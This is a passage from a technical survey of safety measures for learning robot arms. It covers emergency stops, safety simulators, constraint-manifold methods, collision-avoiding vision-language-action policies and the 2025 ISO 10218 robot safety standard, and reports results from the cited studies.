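| Emergency stop switch | Cuts power to the motor | Anything a person in the room notices | Faults when the room is empty |
| Video feed | Shows the machine to a remote operator | Visibly wrong behaviour | Faults when nobody is watching |
| Remote shutoff | Stops the system through a phone application | Faults that the automatic limits miss | Faults that nobody notices; a lost connection |

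Sambhus and colleagues do not report how often each safeguard acted, so their account mostly explains each one's purpose. The only result they give is that, with the learning boundary in place, they observed no violations of the bounds as the policy improved.

At the learning boundary, the controller takes over briefly and training continues, but at the emergency limit the machine shuts down and the rest of the night's training is lost. These two position limits are 0.1 radians apart, or about 3 centimetres at the end of the pendulum, which gives the controller room to turn the swing around. The emergency force limit is 34 times the 50-newton force that the policy was learning to produce, so it protects the machine from breaking but does not keep ordinary forces small.

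The policy could command at most 0.75 amperes, half the power supply's limit. This limit kept the pendulum within safe positions and protected the ball screw that drives it. An untrained policy can also switch the current back and forth abruptly, and the resulting vibration can damage the equipment.

The experiment had two advantages over a robot arm. When the power goes off, gravity returns the pendulum to the bottom of its swing, a safe position and a good place to start again. An arm holding a glass above a table has no equally harmless way to shut down. The experiment also has no loose objects to drop, break or lose in a corner.

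Even here, one fault could defeat both position limits. If the sensor that measures the pendulum's angle slips by 0.2 radians, the controller will let the pendulum swing 0.2 radians too far in one direction before either limit acts. The policy will also learn from false readings. The force and current limits do not use that sensor, but the pendulum can go too far without exceeding them. Sambhus and colleagues therefore give a slipped sensor as an example of when an operator would need the remote shutoff. The operator would cut the power, recalibrate the sensor and resume training. During overnight training, someone would have to be awake and watching the video to do this.

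## Avoiding collisions with known obstacles

A slow arm working over a bin can stop when it touches something. A fast arm may break whatever it hits before a force sensor reacts, so it has to avoid obstacles entirely. Its program can calculate how to do this if it has their positions.

*Robotic Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abelian and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind robot that can keep up a rally of 340 hits with a person. Its six-jointed industrial ABB arm holds a paddle and rides on a gantry, a motorised frame that carries the arm in two directions at up to 2 metres per second. The joints turn at up to 420 or 600 degrees per second, depending on the model of arm. At 420 degrees per second, a single joint moves a paddle held 30 centimetres from its axis at 2.2 metres per second. The robot should hit only the ball, although the table and its own gantry are within reach.

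### A simulator between the policy and the robot

The policy usually outputs a velocity for each of the eight axes (six in the arm, two in the gantry) 100 times a second. These commands go first to a safety simulator, a simplified physics model of the robot and its surroundings. The simulator moves a virtual copy of the robot according to these velocities, then sends the resulting position and velocity to the real robot. If the virtual robot hits an obstacle, a simulated force pushes it away, so the commands sent to the real robot also move it away.

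The obstacles in the simulator are larger than the real ones, which provides a safety margin. Suppose the virtual tabletop is 5 centimetres above the real one, the virtual paddle is half a centimetre above that, and the policy commands a downward speed of 1 metre per second, or 1 centimetre per step. The virtual paddle hits the virtual tabletop and bounces back, so the real paddle stays about 5 centimetres above the real table. The paddle can still move sideways, so the swing continues, whereas an emergency stop would end the rally.

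D'Ambrosio and colleagues also added virtual obstacles to block off dangerous areas. The simulator does not let the paddle go below the height of the table, because in tests the simulator could not keep the arm from getting caught between the table and the gantry. They don't explain this failure, but it may have happened because pushing the arm away from the table can push it toward the gantry. The restriction solves the problem, but the robot can no longer scoop up low balls.

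The policies also learn to avoid collisions during training, which takes place in a separate simulation. In each attempt, a policy can earn two points for hitting and returning the ball, and two more for moving smoothly and staying within the joint limits. It loses a point if the robot hits the table or itself, which usually also ends the attempt. It also loses a point for every time step in which the centre of the paddle is less than 12.5 centimetres above the table. These penalties should make the safety simulator's corrections rarer, but the simulator is still needed because a trained policy can make jittery or unsafe movements, for example after a false detection of the ball.

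### How delay uses up the margin

On average, the arm takes 71 milliseconds to carry out a command and the gantry takes 64.5. Because these delays differ and vary, the arm and gantry can be in a combination of positions that the simulator never checked. The gantry's delay has a standard deviation of 11.5 milliseconds, and at full speed the gantry can travel 2.3 centimetres in that time. If the two delays were constant and equal, they would not cause a collision with a fixed obstacle, because the real robot would follow the simulated path slightly later.

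Position measurements are also about 30 milliseconds old by the time the program uses them. A check that starts from the gantry's measured position may therefore be wrong by another 6 or 7 centimetres at full speed. If something unexpected appears in the robot's path, the gantry travels about 13 centimetres before it begins to respond to a new command. D'Ambrosio and colleagues don't state the size of the safety margin, so readers can't compare it with these distances.

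The policy can learn to allow for a steady delay by swinging earlier. D'Ambrosio and colleagues found that reducing the variation in the delay improved performance more than reducing the delay itself. A wrong value for the delay can easily go unnoticed. When they adapted the system to catch balls, policies trained with a delay 50 per cent longer than the configured one did just as well. They investigated and found that the configured delay was wrong and the true value was close to the longer one. A safety margin based on the configured delay would have been too small.

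The real arm also has to follow the path the simulator checked. ABB's controller interprets speed commands in its own way, so at first the arm did not move as it had in simulation. D'Ambrosio and colleagues replayed recorded movements with different correction factors until the real and simulated movements matched closely.

### The arm maker's own stop

ABB built a separate protective stop into the arm's controller. It locks the arm if it detects a collision, predicts that a joint will leave its range, or finds that a command exceeds a joint's torque limit. D'Ambrosio and colleagues could not see its predictions in advance. Lockups interrupted the experiment, and in the worst cases a joint went out of range and someone had to recalibrate it by hand.

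Much of their own protection was there to keep this stop from triggering. For the joint limits, they added a program that looks 250 milliseconds ahead and caps the speed:

v ≤ (q_max − q) / 0.25

Here q is the commanded joint angle, q_max its upper limit and v the commanded speed. At 30 degrees from the limit, the joint may turn at no more than 120 degrees per second. A joint turning at 420 degrees per second reaches the cap 105 degrees before the limit, which is a large part of many joints' range. D'Ambrosio and colleagues arrived at 250 milliseconds by observing when the ABB controller stopped the arm. They also lowered the maximum joint forces in the safety simulator so that its commands were less likely to demand too much torque.

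The clearest report of damage is about an early prototype, a small arm with hobby-grade motors. Repeated swings and ball impacts during normal use stripped the motors' gears. This was a major reason for switching to industrial robots.

In one set of experiments with the later robot, more than 150 policies faced over 22,500 balls, and someone had to go to the robot only once, when some tape came loose and balls escaped. This suggests that serious collisions were rare. It doesn't show how often the arm locked up, because operators could reset it remotely. D'Ambrosio and colleagues do not report how many times the arm locked up or the simulator made corrections.

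### RMP-VICES: braking near obstacles

The safety simulator corrects commands after the policy has chosen them. Another approach is to build obstacle avoidance into the impedance controller. *RMPs for Safe Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Shaw, Abbatematteo and Konidaris, 2021) starts from VICES, in which the policy chooses both the setpoint and the stiffness of the virtual spring. VICES controls only the end effector, so the policy cannot choose where the elbow goes.

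Their version, RMP-VICES, adds hand-designed rules for obstacles and joint limits. The controller measures the distance from many points along the arm to each obstacle, then combines the acceleration that the task requires with a braking term. In one dimension, this is a weighted average:

a = (a_task + m · a_brake) / (1 + m), where m = v²/r⁴

Here v is the speed toward the obstacle and r is the distance to it. If the distance halves, the weight m grows sixteenfold. If the arm is moving away, m is zero.

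Suppose the task calls for an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared toward an obstacle, the arm is moving at 0.2 metres per second, and the braking term is −2. At a distance of 50 centimetres, the weight on braking, m, is 0.64 and the arm still accelerates at 0.44 metres per second squared. At 20 centimetres, m is 25 and the arm decelerates at 1.85. Shaw and colleagues chose braking over pushing the arm away from the obstacle because braking is less likely to leave the arm stuck between competing forces.

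Shaw and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Kinova Jaco 2 arm. During training, it reduced collisions by 39.8 per cent when the arm opened a door and by 54.6 per cent when it pushed a block. Joint-limit violations fell by more than 90 per cent in all three tasks. They then placed two new spherical obstacles in each scene and ran each trained policy 100 times, ending each run at the first violation.

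| Task | Collisions: VICES | Collisions: RMP-VICES | Joint limits: VICES | Joint limits: RMP-VICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through set points | 56 | 25 | 44 | 22 |
| Opening a door | 61 | 5 | 36 | 11 |
| Pushing a block | 93 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

In the first task, every VICES run ended in a violation, compared with 47 of the RMP-VICES runs. The policies had not trained with these obstacles, but the RMP-VICES controller received their exact positions and could still brake. Collision avoidance made the door task harder. VICES had learned to open the door with the elbow pointing straight up, a posture that often led to collisions with the door. RMP-VICES resisted that posture, and the average reward fell by 38 per cent.

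Shaw and colleagues state that the method has no formal guarantee of stability or of staying within the safe region. A weighted average makes a collision less likely but does not rule it out, and the results depend on careful tuning of the weights. In the first task, the arm still hit an obstacle in a quarter of the runs, even though the controller had the exact position of every object.

### ATACOM: actions that keep to the limits

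ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) redefines the policy's actions so that, under stated assumptions, every action the policy can choose is guaranteed to keep the robot within its limits. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) set out the theory in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* and tested it on a real arm playing air hockey.

A designer first writes each limit as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the robot. For a point that moves in a plane with a wall at x = 1 metre, k is x − 1. ATACOM then adds a slack variable μ, which measures the room left before the limit:

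k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

All combinations of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The robot stays within the limit as long as it moves along this surface. The directions along the surface at a given point form the tangent space at that point.

ATACOM also restricts how fast the slack can change:

μ̇ = α(μ) · u_μ, where α(μ) = e^(βμ) − 1

Here u_μ is an extra internal command, and β determines how close to the wall the slowdown begins. When no room is left, α is zero and the slack can't shrink any further. If the policy asks for a velocity of u₁ toward the wall and u₂ along it, the point actually moves at

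ẋ = u₁ · α/√(1 + α²) and ẏ = u₂

With β = 4, the point moves toward the wall at 99 per cent of the requested speed when it is half a metre away, 44 per cent at 10 centimetres and 4 per cent at 1 centimetre. At the wall, it cannot move closer. At every distance, it can move parallel to the wall at full speed.

The general controller handles many limits at once:

(u_s, u_μ) = −J†ψ − λJ†c + Bu

The command sent to the robot is u_s. The matrix J describes how commands affect the limits, and J† is its pseudo-inverse. The first term compensates for ψ, the rate at which the limits would change without any command, for example because an obstacle is approaching. The second term brings the robot back if it has left the surface by an amount c, and λ sets how strongly. In the third term, the columns of B are the tangent directions, and u is the policy's action. In the wall example, the first two terms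 are zero.

The proof requires an accurate model of how the robot responds, and it requires that the motors can always carry out at least one command that satisfies all the limits. If the model's error is bounded, the robot may still violate the limits, but only by a bounded amount.

### Air hockey on a real arm

Liu and colleagues used a KUKA iiwa, a seven-joint arm, to shoot a puck into a goal. They set 21 limits: 14 on joint angles, 2 on the height of the end effector, 3 to keep it off the table's borders, and 2 to keep the elbow and shoulder above the table. None of the limits applied to contact force.

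In simulation with an accurate model, 0.1 per cent of training attempts violated a limit. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations to the low control rate of 50 commands per second and to small errors in following those commands. Violations were more common when the model overestimated the arm's top speed, because ATACOM then commanded speeds that the arm could not reach. The low-level controller reduced these speeds, so the arm no longer moved in the direction that ATACOM had calculated. Underestimating the top speed was generally safer but made the shots slower.

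The policy scored in 87 per cent of attempts in simulation but only 12 per cent on the real table, mainly because the arm and the puck moved differently there. Liu and colleagues then trained it on the real arm for another 3,000 attempts, which took about 24 hours, with a second robot putting the puck back each time. After that it scored in 71 per cent of attempts, compared with 30 per cent for a conventional planning program, although the planner hit the puck harder. The largest violation measured in the evaluations stayed close to zero, which is strong evidence that an arm can learn fast movements on real hardware without breaking its position limits, at least around a table that does not move.

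Moving obstacles are harder to avoid than stationary ones. Liu and colleagues simulated a point robot among ten obstacles that moved at up to half its top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in every run when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities, but in only 55 per cent of runs when it treated them as stationary at each step. With obstacles one and a half times as fast as the robot, success fell to 87 per cent when it knew their exact velocities and to 24 per cent when it treated them as stationary.

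ATACOM slows the arm near the wall even when the arm is moving away from it. A point 1 centimetre from the wall retreats at only 4 per cent of the requested speed. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by ignoring any limit that an action would move the robot away from. In simulated air hockey, the arm then learned faster and hit the puck harder. The faster motion also caused small violations, because the guarantee still assumes a perfect model and the one used left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller.

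*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) extends ATACOM to more complicated surroundings by describing obstacles with learned distance functions, which estimate how far a point is from a complex shape. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) uses ATACOM to constrain the actions of large general-purpose robot models. The arm can move considerably between one action and the next, so ATACOM has to check the limits more often than the model acts.

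### Contact at the elbow

Two of the air hockey limits protect the elbow and shoulder because a limit on the end effector does not cover them. A limit on force at the end effector does not cover them either, as Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022) showed in *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* with a Franka Panda that wiped ink off a whiteboard. They defined contact as unsafe if the force at the end effector exceeded 40 newtons. Their controller and a version of VICES both stayed at about 5 newtons while wiping, so both were very safe by this measure.

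Zhu and colleagues then covered part of the board with black foam, which the policy had never seen in training. The policy sent the arm to the right, where it struck a plastic bottle that one of the researchers was holding. With VICES, the arm hit the bottle about three times as hard as with their controller, and visibly crushed it. The estimated torque from the contact reached 10 newton-metres with VICES and stayed below 5 with their controller. If the bottle was 25 centimetres from the joint's axis, 10 newton-metres corresponds to 40 newtons, the limit they had set for the end effector. The difference between the controllers would not have shown up in the force at the end effector.

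Both controllers hold the arm in a preferred posture by moving the elbow independently of the hand, which can press the elbow against an obstacle. Zhu and colleagues' controller estimates the torque from outside forces on each joint, using the joints' motion and total torque. When the estimate exceeds 1.5 newton-metres, the controller stops pressing toward the preferred posture in the direction of the contact, while the hand keeps wiping. A push 10 centimetres from a joint's axis must therefore exceed 15 newtons to trigger this response at that joint.

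### When a policy uses the limit

A policy can also stay within its limits and still damage the robot. *Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons* (Guist, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes PAMY2, a four-joint arm with air-driven artificial muscles. The muscles sit in the base and pull on the joints through tendons, so the moving parts weigh only about 1.3 kilograms. In collision tests, the arm produced peak forces similar to those of a Panda and another conventional arm while moving almost four times as fast. Guist and colleagues warn that it could still seriously injure someone at full speed. They also ran it continuously for 25 days and found no significant wear.

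Guist and colleagues then trained a policy to smash table tennis balls, using the real arm and a simulated ball. The reward depended on the ball's speed and how close it landed to a target. The policy learned to play well by moving the arm along the limit of its second joint before striking. The racket reached 12 metres per second, and real balls flew back at about 20 metres per second. But training repeatedly drove the arm to its joint limits, which they considered bad for its longevity. The 25-day test had used preset muscle pressures, so it did not test how the arm would cope with strategies that a policy might discover later.

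Guist and colleagues added a small penalty for reaching the joint limits and report that no other safety measures were needed. A penalty discourages the arm from reaching its limits but doesn't prevent it, and they don't report how often the arm still did so, the size of the penalty, or the amount of wear.

Guist and colleagues don't explain why the strategy worked. One plausible reason is that a joint resting against its stop is in a known position, which makes the start of the swing more repeatable. The stop may also hold the arm back while the muscles build up pressure. A policy learns from the results of its commands, and a limit changes those results in a predictable way. HIL-SERL, for example, raises any setpoint below the floor of the workspace box to the floor itself, so a policy can reach that exact height with an imprecise command.

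Pressing against a software boundary like this leaves little room for error, although it does not wear out a mechanical part. The reward may also favour crossing the boundary. In two of Magliano and colleagues' simulated tasks, policies trained without constraints violated the limits and performed better as a result. When the best movement lies beyond a limit, a policy constrained to stay within it will often operate right beside it. An extra penalty that starts before the limit, like the one at 12.5 centimetres above the table tennis table, encourages the policy to stay farther away.

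### Knowing where things are

Every method described here relies on an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings. The safety simulator needs the shapes and positions of the table and gantry. Shaw and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of every obstacle, and Liu and colleagues needed the position of the table and an accurate model of how the arm responds. If someone leaves a toolbox on the table without adding it to the model, the arm can hit it while obeying every limit.

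Small errors can also add up. Suppose the margin around a table is 5 centimetres. If the table has shifted by 2 centimetres since someone measured it, a new paddle is 1 centimetre longer than the old one, and a delay puts the gantry 2.3 centimetres off, the total error is 5.3 centimetres and the paddle can hit the table. A wider margin would prevent this but would put more low balls out of reach.

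Zhu and colleagues argue that precise geometry is hard to obtain and that some contact is unavoidable in cluttered places. Their controller needs no map of the surroundings, but it does need an accurate model of the arm's mass and motion, and it responds only after the arm touches something. To avoid unmeasured objects, an arm must locate them with cameras or other sensors, and it must track people continuously because they move.

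## Collision limits learned from camera images

Developers want vision-language-action models to work in kitchens and workshops that nobody has measured. These models work from camera images, without the list of obstacles and distances that a filter for known obstacles needs. A laboratory can either reconstruct that geometry from the images or train the model to avoid movements likely to end in a collision.

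*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reconstructs the geometry of the scene. The filter outlines every movable object in the image, uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid around each one, and keeps the gripper away from the ellipsoids. It also has to identify the object the arm is supposed to pick up, because otherwise it would block the grasp. Park and colleagues found that this object can be identified from a component of the π0.5 model that responds most strongly to the part of the image showing the object the arm is approaching.

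In simulation, obstacles moved into the arm's path. The arm collided in 71 per cent of attempts, averaged over four groups of tasks, when the filter located the obstacles only once, at the start. Updating their positions at every step reduced this to 27 per cent. The filter needs calibrated depth cameras and protects only the gripper.

### Failures without a filter

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language-action models without a filter, after training each on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. The simulated tests covered safe grasping, working with simulated people, avoiding objects on a table and avoiding hands that hold objects, each at three levels of difficulty. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule. Average success across the twelve settings ranged from 8 per cent for OpenVLA to 64 per cent for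 π0.5.

Most of π0.5's failures in the obstacle tests were not collisions. When simulated hands held unfamiliar objects in its way, the model succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts, collided in 10 per cent and failed in some other way in 39 per cent. Cui and colleagues describe robots that stopped short, moved back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. A conventional planner with exact object positions succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts and never collided, so most of these tasks were physically possible.

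Giving π0.5 ten times as many demonstrations per task reduced its collision rate only from 12.7 to 10.0 per cent. In a tabletop test, rearranging the objects raised its collision rate from 2.7 to 6.3 per cent.

The collision rate also depends heavily on the test. In Park and colleagues' simulations, π0.5 without a filter collided in 88 per cent of attempts when a fixed obstacle stood near the target. They used the model as it was, whereas Cui and colleagues had trained it on examples of avoiding obstacles.

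### When damage costs nothing

A collision rate treats a light touch and a smashed glass alike. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, added a measure of damage to two existing household simulators. Every object starts with a health value of 100, and contact reduces it at each simulation step by

damage = Λ · max(0, αF∥ + βF⊥ − E)

F∥ is the part of the contact force that lies along the object's acceleration, as in a blow. F⊥ is the rest, as in squeezing something that cannot move. The user sets the weights α and β for the two forces, the load E that the object can bear, and the rate Λ at which damage builds up. If α and β are 1, E is 20 newtons and Λ is 0.5, a 60-newton squeeze removes 20 health points per step and a 15-newton squeeze removes none. One of the simulators also tracks damage from heat and spilled liquid.

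Balaji and colleagues ran Nvidia's GR00T model on these tasks without further training. It opened a microwave door in 92 per cent of simulated attempts, but did so without damage in only 4 per cent. It turned on a stove in 88 per cent, and did so without damage in 8 per cent.

They also trained policies by reinforcement learning in simulation, with and without a penalty proportional to the damage. A policy trained on the task reward alone almost never placed a plate safely. With the penalty, it did so in more than 80 per cent of attempts. Safe completion rose from 20 to 100 per cent for moving a cup of water, but only from 13 to 33 per cent for putting a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects. In the cereal box task, training adjusted only the random input to an existing policy, not the policy itself, which may have limited the improvement.

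For the physical test, Balaji and colleagues trained two policies without the damage penalty. Both learned to imitate simulated demonstrations of shelving the box and pouring water, and each ran ten times per task on a Franka Panda. The first policy learned from demonstrations by people who had received no damage readings. It completed 14 of its 20 attempts, but only 1 safely. For the second, the researchers removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. It completed 15 of 20, 13 of them safely. The trials show that careful demonstrations help. They do not show whether a robot can recognise danger through a camera, because both policies received the objects' positions instead of images.

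### SafeDojo: trial and error in a predicted video

To learn which movements cause collisions, a policy needs examples of collisions. *SafeDojo* (June 2026), by researchers at Peking University and elsewhere, describes how a policy can get this experience without real collisions by practising inside a video model. The model takes an image and eight proposed movements and generates the eight frames that would follow.

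The researchers first collected 1,500 simulated attempts for each group of four tasks, half of which contained a collision. They used these recordings to train the video model on how a scene changes when the arm moves, and to train two predictors. The success predictor estimates from each generated frame whether the task is complete. The contact predictor receives the video model's internal description of the current scene and the eight proposed movements, and estimates for each movement the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle.

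Training then repeats these steps:

1. From one starting image and instruction, the policy proposes 16 different attempts, eight movements at a time.
2. The video model generates the frames for each set of eight movements, and the policy continues from the last frame.
3. The two predictors score every step.
4. The training program makes the movements from better-scoring attempts more likely and those from worse-scoring attempts less likely.

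An attempt's reward is its average success score. Its cost c is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, because a short collision would barely change an average over all steps. For example, if contact is certain in three steps of a 240-step attempt and has zero probability in the rest, the average over all steps is 0.0125, while the average of the 16 highest is 0.19.

The program measures how far each attempt's reward and cost lie above or below the average of the 16, in standard deviations. It combines the two results, Aʳ and Aᶜ, into one score:

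A = Aʳ − ηAᶜ

After each round it adjusts the weight η on contact:

η ← max(0, η + 0.05 · (c̄ − 0.2))

Here c̄ is the average cost of the 16 attempts and 0.2 is the budget. This is the self-tuning penalty described earlier. If the average cost is 0.4, η rises by 0.01.

Training lasts only 20 to 100 rounds, so the starting value of η matters a lot. On one simulated task, the policy finished without a collision in 38 per cent of attempts when η started at 0.1, 58 per cent at 0.2 and 26 per cent at 0.6. In practice, someone still has to tune the weight by hand.

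The budget also permits collisions, because three steps of certain contact have a cost of 0.19, just within the limit. On the same simulated task, the selected policy had an average predicted cost of 0.10, half the budget, yet it hit the obstacle in 28 per cent of test attempts. *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting the predicted budget does not prove that the deployed policy meets the original safety constraint.

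### SafeDojo's results in simulation and on real arms

In simulation, with obstacles placed as in training, SafeDojo finished 53.25 per cent of attempts without a collision. The next best method, SafeVLA, finished 45 per cent. SafeVLA also uses a cost budget but trains its policy in the simulator itself. When the researchers moved the obstacles to positions not used in training, SafeDojo finished 49.62 per cent and SafeVLA 49.50 per cent, a difference of about one attempt in 800.

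SafeDojo's improvement with familiar obstacle positions came mostly from completing tasks more often. Averaged over the 16 tasks, SafeDojo collided in 27 per cent of attempts and SafeVLA in 29 per cent. SafeDojo completed the task in 64.5 per cent of attempts and SafeVLA in 54.25 per cent, whether or not the arm collided. AEGIS, a filter that works from obstacle geometry, collided in 18.5 per cent of attempts but completed the task in only 32 per cent.

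The physical tests used Franka arms with a box in the way. Each method had ten trials on each of five tasks, for a total of 50. The table gives the number of completed trials, followed by the number completed without touching the box. WoVR also trains in a learned video model but has no contact cost.

| Task (10 trials per method) | SafeDojo | SafeVLA | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 9 / 9 | 6 / 5 | 9 / 4 |
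| Pick out an apple | 10 / 9 | 6 / 6 | 9 / 4 |
| Put bread in a toaster | 7 / 7 | 4 / 3 | 6 / 2 |
| Stack blocks | 6 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 1 |
| Stack blocks with two arms | 6 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 0 |
| All tasks | 38 / 35 | 20 / 18 | 33 / 11 |

The comparison with WoVR is the best evidence from physical trials that the contact cost matters. WoVR completed nearly as many trials as SafeDojo but touched the box in two thirds of them. The contact cost may not explain the whole difference, because SafeDojo trained a separate policy for each task, while WoVR trained one for each group of simulated tasks.

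With only ten trials per task, nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. SafeDojo touched the box in 3 of its 38 completed trials, but the published results do not include collision counts for the 12 failed ones, so it could have touched the box in anywhere from 3 to 15 of the 50 trials.

All the collision examples came from simulation. To adapt the system to the real arms, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. The contact predictor learned only whether contact occurred, not how hard it was, so a light touch against the box counts the same as a hard impact. Training produces an ordinary policy, and *SafeDojo* describes no filter that checks the policy's commands during operation, though it recommends adding monitoring and human oversight.

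### VLA-Stem: changing the motion but not the model

Retraining a large model can spoil skills it already has. *VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this by placing a small second policy between the model and the arm. The large model, π0.5, proposes eight movements, which the system treats as a path to follow. At every step, the small policy receives this path, the arm's posture, and the position and size of up to three obstacles, and outputs the movement the arm makes.

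The small policy learns in simulation, first without obstacles, then with fixed ones and finally with moving ones. At each step it earns a reward for staying near the path:

r = e^(−7d)

Here d combines the distance from the path, in metres, with the error in the gripper's orientation. If the orientation is right, straying 10 centimetres from the path halves the reward. The reward does not depend on when the arm reaches each point, so the arm can wait for an obstacle to pass. When Zou and colleagues instead rewarded the policy for matching the model's movements step by step, its average success rate at putting objects into a container fell from 63 to 30 per cent.

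Only a penalty discourages collisions: each step of contact costs 1 point, and completing the task earns 1.2.

Zou and colleagues simulated three tasks, each with fixed and with moving obstacles, and ran 3,200 attempts in each of the six settings. On average, VLA-Stem finished 52.8 per cent of attempts without a collision, compared with 23.7 per cent for the strongest safety baseline, a version of the AEGIS filter. Both received the exact positions of the obstacles. VLA-Stem collided in 21 per cent of attempts and the filter in 29 per cent, a smaller gap, so much of VLA-Stem's advantage again came from finishing tasks. The filter's corrections often spoiled a grasp or pushed the arm so far off course that the model could not recover. Without any protection, π0.5 finished 6 per cent of attempts and collided in 74 per cent.

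The group then tested the system on a real UR7e arm in two tasks, with either fixed or moving obstacles. Each method had 15 trials for each of the four combinations, or 60 in total. Across these sets of 15, the unprotected model collided in 73 to 100 per cent of trials and succeeded in 0 to 20 per cent. With VLA-Stem, the arm collided in 20 to 40 per cent and succeeded in 47 to 60 per cent. This is a large improvement for a policy trained only in simulation, but the arm still hit something in three to six of every 15 trials.

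An extra camera located the real obstacles using printed markers, so the trials tested whether the arm could avoid obstacles in known positions, not whether it could find them. The small policy would receive no information about an unmarked cup or hand.

### ShieldVLA: separating the task from recovery

SafeDojo weighs task success against contact across a whole attempt. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, instead decide at each step which of the two the policy should learn from. Their method estimates the worst moment that lies ahead:

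V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t of γᵗℓ(sₜ) ]

The safety margin ℓ is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. If V is below zero, no policy can avoid a violation from state s. When the safety estimate for the policy's next action is well above zero, the training program improves only the task reward. Otherwise, it adjusts the action only to raise the safety estimate. The two objectives are separated only during training, and the finished policy runs without a filter.

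The margins come from a vision-language model that rates each image for dangers such as being close to an obstacle. Tayal and Nambi tested ShieldVLA only in simulation. With a Franka arm reaching past a cylinder, it succeeded without a violation in 45 per cent of attempts, compared with 34 per cent for SafeVLA. When they replaced the ratings with a simple record of collisions, the safety cost fell further, but success dropped to 25 per cent.

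### Safer driving without advance warning

ShieldVLA relies on a general image model to recognise danger before contact. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026), Tetteh and Fleming tested whether such a model does this, using simulated driving rather than robot arms. They used an unmodified version of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to compare images from the simulation with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

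Camera images that matched descriptions of safe driving added a bonus to the reward, and those that matched descriptions of danger adjusted the weight on collisions. The share of episodes with a collision cost above four times the budget fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent in the setting with the densest traffic and largest map. It rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent in the easiest setting, although that comparison used only three training runs per method. Some of the improvement in dense traffic may have come from cars driving less.

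Tetteh and Fleming then tested whether the scores gave advance warning of collisions in a separate racing simulation. They compared scores from the last 1 to 40 steps before a collision with scores from other moments without contact. If the scores gave no warning, a step before a collision would have the higher score about half the time. In every comparison, it had the higher score less than half the time, even for the descriptions of danger. They did not run this test in the traffic simulation, where safety had improved.

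The danger scores also had almost no influence on training. The program averaged them over a whole round, which discarded their timing, and they changed the weight on collisions by at most 0.00036. The improvement must therefore have come from something else, most likely the reward bonus, but the experiment could not show how the bonus helped.

A drop in collisions therefore doesn't prove that a predictor can anticipate them. SafeDojo's contact predictor is more likely than CLIP to do so, because it was trained on labelled collisions and receives the movements that the arm is about to make. It predicts eight movements ahead. At 20 commands per second, the rate Park and colleagues used on the same set of tasks, eight movements take 0.4 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in that time.

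On simulated data kept out of its training, the predictor gave a step with contact a higher probability than a step without contact 91 to 97 per cent of the time. But this figure includes steps at which the robot was already touching the obstacle, which are easier to recognise. On one simulated task, when the policy that SafeDojo started from had a collision, it spent about 62 steps of that attempt in contact. A predictor that only recognised existing contact could therefore score well. *SafeDojo* does not report a separate result for the steps just before first contact, which would show how much warning the predictor gives.

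A predictor that detects a collision only after contact has begun may be good enough for training, because the program scores each attempt as a whole and can still discourage the movements that led to the collision. A safety filter built on the same predictor would need a warning early enough to stop the arm.

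## International safety limits for robots near people

The limits above mostly protect the robot and the objects around it. When people work near an arm, its operators also need to know how far away a person must be for the arm to stop in time, and how hard the arm may touch someone if it doesn't. For factory robots, the usual reference is ISO 10218, a two-part standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. The revision incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people.

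### What robot makers and integrators must do

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the arm as its maker sells it, without a gripper or a task. The maker must provide safety functions, such as a protective stop and speed monitoring, and measure the arm's stopping time and stopping distance. Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the ISO working group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, counts more than 20 required safety functions in *Warning! Explicit Content*, up from a few in the 2011 edition of the standard.

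ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, for which the integrator is responsible. The integrator adds the gripper, the workpieces and the program, assesses the risks, sets the safety functions and checks the result. Nelson Shea points out that a company that buys an arm and sets it up itself takes on these duties. The same would apply to a laboratory that puts a gripper and a learned policy on a research arm, since ISO lists laboratories among the workplaces covered.

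ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because an arm's safety for shared work depends on how it is used. The same arm may be suitable for working beside a person when it hands over foam blocks but not when it holds a knife. Therefore, only the whole application, including its program and workpieces, can pass validation.

The standard does not apply to household products or to places open to the public, so it does not cover a robot folding laundry in someone's home, as in Physical Intelligence's tests. It also excludes hazards that arise when an arm moves around on a mobile platform. For a wheeled robot like AgiBot's G2, an integrator would need other rules to cover the risk of the base hitting someone.

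### Two robot classes and their required reliability

The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. According to Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, a Class I robot must meet three conditions:

- Its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms.
- Its tool can move no faster than 250 millimetres per second.
- It can press with no more than 50 newtons, measured in a prescribed test.

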